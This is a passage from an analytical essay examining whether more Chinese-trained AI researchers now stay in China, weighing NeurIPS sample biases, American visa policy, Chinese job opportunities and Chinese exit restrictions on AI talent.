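The Economist's and Carnegie China's retention rates are almost the same. The Economist gives 58 percent for 2022, so the rise is 10 points by its figures and 12 by Carnegie China's. The 58 percent appears to come from MacroPolo's older version of the 2022 data, which would make the 2025 figure the only new measurement. If The Economist also dropped authors it could not trace, its figure could have some of the same bias.

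The two studies agree less on where researchers trained. Carnegie China reports higher shares than The Economist for both China and the United States. Either Carnegie China's sample has too few people from other countries, or The Economist included researchers with unknown degrees in its totals. This discrepancy matters more for China's lead over the United States than for retention. China's growing share of first degrees accounts for about half of the rise in its share of top researchers, and the evidence for that half is weaker than the evidence for the half that comes from graduates staying.

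Retention was also rising before Carnegie China changed the sampling. It rose about 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, measured from the 2019 rate in Sheehan and Zhuang, with a simple margin of error of about 7 points. Fully accounting for co-authors would make that margin much wider, but the rise would still be hard to attribute to chance.

### What researchers write about themselves

The 2025 career histories come from profiles that researchers fill in themselves, and out-of-date profiles could distort the retention rate in either direction. The rate would be too low if someone had moved from Seattle to Shanghai without updating their profile, and could be too high if a new Tsinghua graduate had just started a job in Seattle and not yet updated theirs. Researchers have some reason to keep their current affiliation up to date, since they submit their papers through the same website.

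Deliberate omissions from public profiles would be more likely to push the rate up. The Economist reports that Purdue University withdrew offers to more than 100 graduate students in 2025, most of them Chinese, after lawmakers asked it to document researchers' ties to Chinese institutions. The Economist also found that some Chinese researchers at AI meetings in America felt they had to make clear they were not corporate spies. Facing such suspicion, a few Chinese researchers in America might leave a Chinese university off their profiles. They would then disappear from the sample or count as trained somewhere else, and China would seem to have lost fewer people than it had. No direct evidence shows that this happens often. The Economist found a nearly identical rate, which is mildly reassuring, but it may have relied on some of the same public information.

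### Students who have not chosen a job yet

If Ma and Yang followed MacroPolo (2019) in assigning doctoral students to the country where they study, they counted a student in Shanghai as working in China even if she planned to move to California after graduating.

The Economist, citing the data firm Digital Science, reports that 47 percent of China's active AI researchers are students, compared with about 30 percent in the West. If the same share applied to the 4,056 Chinese-trained researchers in China in the 2025 sample, about 1,900 of them were students. More than a third of those students, 715, would have to move abroad later, with no one coming back, for the retention rate to fall to its 2022 level. The 2022 rate presumably included students as well, so counting them could inflate the rise only if they had become a larger share of the sample or more likely to leave after graduating.

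The Economist also found that, among Chinese NeurIPS researchers with graduate degrees from abroad, the share who had returned to China rose from 12 percent in 2019 to 28 percent in 2025. Most of these researchers were probably no longer studying wherever they could find a place, so counting students is unlikely to explain the rise.

Returnees are still a small part of the total. The Economist found that by 2025 about three-fifths of researchers with Chinese first degrees had continued their studies in China. If 28 percent of the remaining two-fifths came back, they would account for about 11 points of the 68 percent who worked in China, and people who did their graduate studies in China would account for the other 57. Many of them may still have been students, so for a large part of the sample the 69 percent measures where people trained rather than where they will spend their careers.

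### A conference four times the size

NeurIPS accepted 1,428 papers in 2019, according to MacroPolo, and 5,823 in 2025. The Economist reports that the organizers accepted roughly a quarter of more than 21,000 submissions in 2025, about the same proportion as in 2022. But an author in the top quarter of 21,000 submissions isn't necessarily as accomplished as one in the top quarter of 10,000. That depends on whether the added submissions were as good as the earlier ones.

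Ma and Yang acknowledge that the conference has grown in popularity but say its authors are still considered elite. That growth could still have raised the retention rate if most of the added authors were younger people who had never left China. Suppose the strongest 46 percent of the 2025 authors, roughly the share the conference would have had room for in 2022, stayed in China at the 2022 rate of 56.6 percent. The overall rate would reach 68.7 percent if 79 percent of the rest stayed.

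Even then, the rise would be real, since those people do work in China, but it would be among a broader group of researchers, with little change among the most accomplished. Comparing only researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, as MacroPolo did for its top 2 percent, would help show whether the rise extends to the most accomplished.

### Reasons to publish in China

The Economist suggests that researchers in China may have stronger incentives to present at NeurIPS, because academic scientists there often need papers at top conferences to win promotion. China's culture of open-source AI may also encourage companies to let their staff publish. Both would make researchers in China more likely to appear in the sample than equally good researchers elsewhere, including Chinese-trained ones in America, so the measured retention rate would be too high.

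A constant incentive would inflate the 2022 and 2025 rates alike and have much less effect on the difference between them. The incentive could produce the whole rise only if it had become much stronger in those three years. About 1,650 of the 4,056 Chinese-trained researchers in China, or two in five, would have to have had a paper at NeurIPS in 2025 only because of that change. If the share were one in ten, the rate without them would be about 66 percent, and most of the rise would remain.

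Xi Chunying made a related criticism two months before Carnegie China's study came out, in *中国AI真的超过美国了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. Xi was responding to two charts, widely shared online, that had led many readers to conclude that China had overtaken America in AI as a whole. One showed that more NeurIPS first authors worked in China than in any other country, and the other repeated MacroPolo's finding that 47 percent of top researchers had undergraduate degrees from China.

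Xi thought this conclusion did not follow, but agreed that more Chinese-trained researchers were staying in China. First authors at one conference are only some of a country's AI researchers and don't measure its overall strength, and some people who went to college in China work elsewhere. This is a fair objection to the more excited headlines, but it has little bearing on the retention rate, which measures something narrower.

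### Researchers whom American labs keep out of sight

The opposite problem affects the United States. The Economist notes that America's leading talent is increasingly concentrated in secretive frontier labs. If a Chinese-trained researcher leaves Stanford for one of these labs and stops publishing, she drops out of the sample, and China's measured retention rate rises even though she is still in the United States.

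Many of the 100 researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang followed have moved from American universities into the private sector since 2019. Of the 41 who were at American companies by 2025, Carnegie China's count could include only those who still had papers at NeurIPS.

The ranking of institutions also suggests that American companies have become less visible. Google, Microsoft and Meta were all in the top ten in 2022, according to Herald Economy, but only Google remained in 2025. Secrecy may be one reason, but growth in Asia also seems to have pushed some American institutions down. Three Chinese universities and South Korea's KAIST joined the top ten, while Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley dropped out, even though universities normally want their researchers to publish.

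A rough calculation shows how much secrecy might affect China's retention rate. By the earlier estimate, about 1,900 Chinese-trained NeurIPS authors worked in the United States in 2022. If 41 percent of them, about 780 people, were at American companies by 2025 and none published at the conference, counting them would lower China's 2025 rate from 69 to about 65 percent. Counting twice as many would lower it to 62 percent.

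For the sample to explain the whole rise, the number of Chinese-trained researchers of NeurIPS standard who work at American labs but don't publish at the conference would have to have grown by about 3,150 since 2022. That is about as many as there already are among the conference's authors in America. The Economist examined 483 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-5, including some in marketing and design, and found that 15 percent, or about 72 people, had at least one degree from a Chinese institution. Google, Meta and other companies employ many more, but 3,150 would still be a large number to be missing from the conference.

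Chinese incentives and American secrecy both push the rate upward, so their effects can add up. If one in ten of the Chinese-trained authors in China were in the sample because of stronger incentives, and 780 researchers in America had dropped out of it because of secrecy, the corrected rate would be about 63 percent, and the rise would be half as large. Both inputs are guesses, but they show why the direction of the change is much more certain than its size.

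### Counts from outside the conference

The Economist also counted lead authors and found that in 2025, for the first time, more NeurIPS papers had lead authors based in China than in either America or Europe. That count avoids the problem of missing degrees, but it can't show how many Chinese graduates stayed. The website AI World counted the different affiliations on each 2025 paper, so one author with posts at a university and a company can add two to the total. Both counts share the biases of NeurIPS, the source of their data.

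Digital Science's count covers far more people. According to 凤凰网, it found 51,000 active AI researchers in China and 14,000 in the United States, a ratio of more than three to one, compared with 1.2 to one among Carnegie China's top researchers. The broader count supports the view that China has a very large research workforce, and it doesn't depend on one conference. But it doesn't measure retention, and if Digital Science identifies researchers through their publications, it too will miss people in secretive labs.

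NSDPI's *Artificial Intelligence Knowledge Supply Chain* (2024), by researchers at the University of Virginia, came closer to testing retention. The researchers developed their own method of analyzing top researchers' training, publications and affiliations, and found that the number trained in China had risen sharply and that fewer researchers were staying in the United States after their training. The study came out a year before the 2025 conference, so Carnegie China's new sampling can't have influenced it, though it still relies partly on publications.

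Workforce data are the evidence least tied to academic papers. interface's *Talent in talent out* (2026), a policy brief covering April 2024 to September 2025, found that the share of Chinese-trained AI talent was falling across several major hubs. The brief suggests that Beijing's efforts to attract people back are "seemingly" working. The decline fits a rise in retention, but the share would also fall if those hubs had hired more people from other countries.

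A web page called *The Global AI Talent Tracker*, labeled version 3.0, contradicts all of this. It puts the share of top Chinese-educated researchers who remain in China at only 11 percent, down from 16 percent in 2019. There is little reason to trust the 11 percent figure. The page is on an archive site for MacroPolo's work, but MacroPolo said when it closed that it would publish nothing new there. The page describes an analysis of every author at three conferences that together accepted more than 9,000 papers, yet it counts only 4,622 researchers. Its 2019 figure is also less than half the 37 percent that Sheehan and Zhuang took from MacroPolo's original data.

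## Which cause did more, and whether staying is a choice

Most of the rise in China's retention rate since 2019 came from graduates who stayed in China for graduate school, not from people who went abroad and returned. American student-visa rules and the quality of Chinese universities directly affect where people go for graduate school. Pay at companies like DeepSeek probably matters more to people who have already finished it.

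According to The Economist, about a third of Chinese-trained NeurIPS authors worked in China in 2019, and 68 percent did in 2025. Over the same period, the share of those with foreign graduate degrees who had moved back rose from 12 to 28 percent. If that share had stayed at 12 percent and everything else in 2025 had been the same, about 62 percent would have been working in China. By this rough estimate, more frequent returns account for about 6 points of the 35-point rise.

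The contribution of returnees would be larger if more people had gone abroad. In 2019 probably around three-quarters had done so, compared with two-fifths in 2025. Using the 2019 proportion raises the returnees' contribution to about 12 points, but about two-thirds of the rise still comes from people who did their graduate study in China.

### What happened too late to matter

NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2025* set May 15, 2025, as the deadline for full papers and September 18 as the date authors would learn the results. Later events could hardly change who was in the sample. They could affect only where an author was working, and only if the author moved and updated their online profile before Ma and Yang collected the data.

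Several of the best-known American measures came after the paper submission deadline. Marco Rubio announced his plan to revoke Chinese students' visas 13 days after the deadline, and Donald Trump announced the $100,000 H-1B payment the day after authors learned whether their papers had been accepted.

DeepSeek released R1 four months before the deadline, so the model's success might have persuaded a few engineers to move that spring. But most doctoral students who submitted papers in 2025 had chosen a graduate school between about 2020 and 2023, when DeepSeek did not exist or was still obscure. They made that choice under Proclamation 10043, and many also faced pandemic travel limits.

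The table shows which causes could have affected each group by the time of the 2025 count.

| Possible cause | Began | Students choosing a graduate school, 2020–2023 | Researchers already employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expansion of AI at Chinese universities | Before 2020 | Yes | Yes, through academic jobs |
| China Initiative | 2018 | Yes, through fear | Yes |
| Pandemic travel limits | 2020 | Yes | Yes |
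| Proclamation 10043 | June 2020 | Yes | Very little |
| Hiring boom after ChatGPT | Late 2022 | Only the last of them | Yes |
| DeepSeek's fame | January 2025 | No | Very little |

The timing of Proclamation 10043 fits well with the rise in students staying in China. Most doctoral authors at the 2022 conference had started their programs between 2017 and 2021, so only the last two of those five entering classes had chosen a school under the order. By 2025, nearly all doctoral authors had done so. The order is a much weaker explanation for people with jobs, because it does not cover H-1B visas and exempts permanent residents. Better jobs in China are a more likely reason for them to move.

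Retention rose by about 20 percentage points between 2019 and 2022, when the proclamation had affected few doctoral authors, and by 12 points in the next three years. If the proclamation were the main cause, retention should have risen faster after 2022.

Comparing changes in percentage points slightly understates the later change, because fewer people were left to retain. The share of Chinese-trained researchers working outside China fell by 31 percent in the first period and 28 percent in the second, almost the same pace. The Economist's figures show more of a slowdown, with a fall of about 37 percent in the first period and 24 percent in the second. Neither set of figures shows the acceleration you would expect if the proclamation, or the AI boom after ChatGPT, had been the main cause.

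A steady pace is easier to explain by a long-running change, such as the improvement of Chinese universities. NSDPI finds that US retention of the top AI researchers trained there, of all nationalities, has also declined steadily since 2009, long before the proclamation. But the pandemic may have increased China's retention in the first period just as the proclamation did in the second, which could also have produced a steady pace.

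### Why didn't more go to other countries?

The share of Chinese-trained researchers working in the United States fell by 10.6 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. The share working in countries other than China and the United States, such as Britain, Canada and Singapore, also fell, from 11.6 to 10.1 percent, according to figures in Herald Economy. If American barriers had simply diverted Chinese graduates, these other countries should have gained some of them. Their share would have risen to about 17 percent if they had gained half of what the United States lost.

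This supports the explanation that opportunities in China are keeping graduates there. Students who can't get into the United States can still apply to Toronto or Singapore, and more would presumably have done so if Chinese labs were still as far behind as they were a decade ago.

There are other possible explanations. Universities in smaller countries have fewer places, and a student refused an American visa in July may have no other foreign offer. Pandemic restrictions made every foreign country harder to reach. The Chinese total may also include some students who went to Hong Kong instead of the United States, if Ma and Yang followed MacroPolo in counting Hong Kong institutions as Chinese.

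But opportunities in China don't easily explain by themselves why the share in the United States fell by a third while the share in third countries fell by only about an eighth.

If that fall of an eighth measures China's growing appeal, and the American share would have fallen by the same proportion without any new barriers, then China's appeal would account for about 5.6 points of the 12.1-point rise in retention. Factors specific to the United States would account for the other 6.5. These could include visa rules and fear of investigation, but also Chinese recruiters' focus on Silicon Valley.

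This split is only a rough illustration, because the 2022 sample had only about 170 Chinese-trained researchers in third countries.

The margin of error on the change in their share is about 1.8 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of 3.3 points to a slight rise. Across that range, China's appeal could explain anything from all of the rise in retention to none of it.

For some people, the question of which cause did more has no answer. A Harbin graduate, for example, might be unable to get a visa to study in Michigan and then turn down Toronto because Tsinghua has a better lab. He would have left China if either the visa rules or Tsinghua's lab had not been there, so it took both to keep him.

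### Graduates of other countries

Proclamation 10043 applies only to Chinese nationals, so graduates of South Korean, Indian and European universities are a useful comparison. If the share of them staying in their home countries had risen as much as it has in China, the proclamation would look less important.

Ma and Yang's takeaways give retention rates for South Korea and Europe in 2025 but not in 2022. The study describes China as having "superseded" Europe, which implies that Europe's 2022 rate was above China's 56.6 percent. Europe's rate was 60.1 percent in 2025, so it can have risen by at most about 3.5 points, while China's rose by 12.

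China's rise since 2022 was therefore not just part of a worldwide trend. But the comparison can't separate the two causes, because Europe has had neither the proclamation nor an AI boom like China's.

Retention also rose in other countries between 2019 and 2022. MacroPolo found in its regional notes that Asia-Pacific countries had generally become better at keeping the researchers they trained, though Australia had become worse. Germany and France had also improved notably. MacroPolo warned that some of these samples were very small. India's retention rate rose as well. None of these countries' graduates faced Proclamation 10043, but all of them lived through the pandemic, so some of China's 20-point rise in those years was probably unrelated to policies aimed at China.

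India's experience after 2022 is harder to interpret. Ma and Yang report that "the share of Indian talent working in the United States fell as well." If they mean that a smaller proportion of Indian-trained researchers now work there, then the decline includes a group the proclamation doesn't apply to. But they could mean that Indian-trained researchers make up a smaller share of all the researchers working in the United States, which might have happened simply because India's share of the whole sample fell from 6.2 to 4 percent.

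Broader workforce data suggest that some European countries are also keeping more people. Germany, Finland and Switzerland had all increased their share of locally trained AI professionals by September 2025, according to interface. These data cover a much larger group than the authors at one conference, so they don't contradict the limit on Europe's rise.

China stands out more clearly in training. NSDPI found that, of the 36 leading countries for AI research, only China had increased the number of researchers it trained at home. This fits the evidence that the main change was in where Chinese graduates went to graduate school, but it doesn't show whether they preferred Chinese universities or had trouble reaching American ones.

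A better test would compare Chinese researchers who studied in different foreign countries. If US barriers were driving people home, the share returning should have risen more among those with American graduate degrees than among those with British or Canadian ones. The Economist reports a rise from 12 to 28 percent, but its figures combine all foreign countries, so they can't show whether this happened.

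### What researchers say they want

Asking researchers directly avoids some of these problems. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 524 people who had published at NeurIPS or another leading machine-learning conference. Of these, 91 percent said professional opportunities were important in deciding where to move, while just under half said the same of ease of immigration or immigration incentives.

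Jobs also ranked first in an earlier survey, cited by Zwetsloot and colleagues, of people with AI doctorates who had chosen to leave the United States. Fifty-eight percent said job opportunities elsewhere were highly relevant to their decision, 57 percent said the same of family and friends, and a third of respondents pointed to the American immigration system.

These answers favor opportunities over barriers, but Zwetsloot and colleagues collected them in September and October 2019, before the pandemic and the proclamation, and only 21 respondents lived in China. The survey is more useful as a record of what researchers wanted before most of the rise. Even then, 53 percent of respondents with Chinese first degrees who lived outside China put their chance of moving there within three years above 25 percent.

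The factor people care about most may also not be the one that changed their behavior. Almost everyone cares about good jobs, but if jobs in China had improved only slightly while visas had become much harder to get, visas could still explain most of the change. A survey of published researchers also leaves out students who gave up on research after a visa refusal.

The survey by Xie and colleagues is more recent, but it covered only scientists who already had faculty jobs in America. It left out students who finished a first degree in China after 2020 and stayed there for graduate school, whose reasons matter most here.

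### Chinese limits on travel

American rules can stop a researcher from entering the United States, and Chinese authorities can stop one from leaving China. The retention rate includes both researchers who could not leave and those who never wanted to, without distinguishing between them.

China has long restricted travel by academics, public employees and executives of state-owned companies. The focus on AI and the extension to private companies are new, according to *China restricts travel for top AI talent* (Nusca, 2026). The table lists the main steps since 2025.

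| When | Measure | Whom it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported around March 1, 2025 | Instructions to avoid traveling to the United States | Leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers | Unnamed sources in The Wall Street Journal |
| Reported May 26, 2026 | Official approval needed before traveling abroad | Some senior AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek | Unnamed sources in Bloomberg |
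| In force September 15, 2026 | Possible exit ban for breaking technology-export rules | Any Chinese citizen who breaks them in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security | Published regulation |
| Reported September 28, 2026 | Approval needed for family members' trips | Spouses and children of some AI and chip executives | Unnamed sources in Bloomberg |

GZERO Media (2025) described the 2025 instructions, which were not a formal ban, as warnings from officials in technology hubs such as Beijing and Shanghai. *China tells its AI leaders to avoid US travel over security concerns* (Timsina, 2025) reports that the authorities worried that experts might reveal confidential information about China's progress. They also feared that the United States could detain executives and use them as bargaining chips.

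The approval requirement is stricter, but the evidence for it is still limited. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) relied on anonymous sources. Ghosh (2026) noted in *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* that Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Nusca pointed out that it was unclear whether officials were choosing people by seniority or role.

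Bloomberg's September report added that some relatives need approval even for short trips, and that Beijing plans to cover more people over time. *怕都跑去美國？*, a Taiwanese summary of the report (黃, 2026), stresses that this is not a blanket travel ban. It is also unclear whether the rule applies to the families of everyone under restrictions.

In one case, Chinese officials went beyond requiring approval and stopped the co-founders of Manus, an AI company founded in China but based in Singapore, from leaving China, according to Nusca. In April 2026, officials also demanded that Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of the company.

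### The exit rules of September 2026

The published regulation is narrower than the approval requirement and much better documented. Xinhua's *China unveils regulation on exit, entry administration* (2026) reported on July 31 that Premier Li Qiang had signed the decree issuing it. The regulation has 19 articles, many of which concern matters such as travel safety, false visa applications and agencies that arrange travel documents.

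Article 4 is the one that matters most for AI researchers. In the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), it lets the commerce ministry and other central departments bar a citizen from leaving if two conditions hold:

- the person has violated rules such as those on export controls or the import and export of technology;
- the violation may endanger China's industrial or technological security.

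The article sets no time limit for such a ban, but for people who commit crimes abroad that endanger national security, it sets a range of six months to three years from their return.

Song and Guan (2026), writing for the law firm Han Kun, conclude that the regulation creates no general system of exit approval and that the authorities are not allowed to stop someone from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. The approval that Alibaba and DeepSeek staff reportedly need must therefore have some other basis.

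The regulation could still make it riskier to leave a Chinese lab for an American one. Song and Guan advise companies to pay particular attention when employees join overseas competitors, and to consider whether even a conversation could transfer controlled technology across a border. An engineer who knows how DeepSeek trains its models might be unsure whether she could take a job in California without breaking the rules.

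The authorities must normally give a person barred from leaving the country written notice of the facts, the reasons and how to appeal. They can withhold the notice if it could affect national security or a criminal investigation. In those cases, the person might learn of the ban only at the airport.

Beijing presents the rules as a response to new problems in cross-border travel. Shanghai Municipal Government's *China issues new regulation on exit-entry administration* (2026) says they aim to protect travelers' rights as well as national sovereignty, security and development interests. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026) reports that China's internet regulator said the rules target people involved in illegal cross-border activities, not ordinary travelers. The consultancy Trivium saw the rules as another sign that China is serious about stopping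 the transfer of important technology.

### Could these limits have raised the 2025 figure?

The exit rules took effect 16 months after the NeurIPS deadline, so they cannot explain the 2025 retention rate. The News International mentioned them in its story about the study, which could lead readers to think they do. Bloomberg reported the approval requirement a year after the deadline, too late to have had much effect on the rate.

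The warnings about traveling to America came about ten weeks before the deadline. They applied to a small group of leading figures and concerned trips rather than emigration, so their effect must have been tiny. Older restrictions on academics and state employees may have kept some people in China, but those also existed in 2022, so they would explain the rise only if they had become much tighter since then.

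The students who account for most of the rise therefore had two known limits on their choice, American visa rules and the pandemic. It is not known how many of them wanted to leave.

The new limits could change the results of later editions. Based on the earlier estimate of about 14,700 Chinese-trained NeurIPS authors worldwide, the retention rate would rise by one percentage point for every 147 authors the limits kept in China. Most companies could not account for that many alone, but a few together could if Beijing extended the approval requirement across the industry.

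The limits could also lower retention. A Chinese researcher at Google who is considering a job at DeepSeek now has to think about whether he could still visit friends in California and whether his wife would need permission to travel. Students in China might leave the country before they join a company whose staff face restrictions. Ma told the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao in May 2026 that in keeping talent "carrots are more important than sticks."

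### Data that would separate the causes

The career histories that Ma and Yang collected contain some of the necessary data. Separate rates for people who never left, people who returned and people still in graduate school would show which groups account for the rise. Grouping authors by the year of their first degree would show whether it was sudden or gradual. A sudden jump among those who graduated in 2020 would suggest the proclamation or the pandemic as the cause, while a gradual increase would suggest slower changes in China.

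The best test of the proclamation's effect would be to compare Chinese universities. Graduates of Harbin Institute of Technology have reported visa refusals under the proclamation, while graduates of many other universities face little risk of one. If the proclamation did much to raise retention, the rate should have increased more at Harbin than at universities with similar students but little risk of refusal. Better jobs in China should have affected both groups. Researchers would have to infer from reported refusals which universities the proclamation covers.

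American computer science departments know which Chinese applicants they admitted and which of those never arrived, and could ask those students whether the reason was a visa refusal or a better offer. That would miss students who never applied, so a survey of recent graduates in China would also need to ask which countries they had considered and why they ruled them out.

Researchers could measure the effect of China's own limits by comparing how many people left companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek for foreign employers before and after May 2026. Departures from Chinese universities over the same period would provide a baseline, as long as the new approval requirement did not also apply to the universities.
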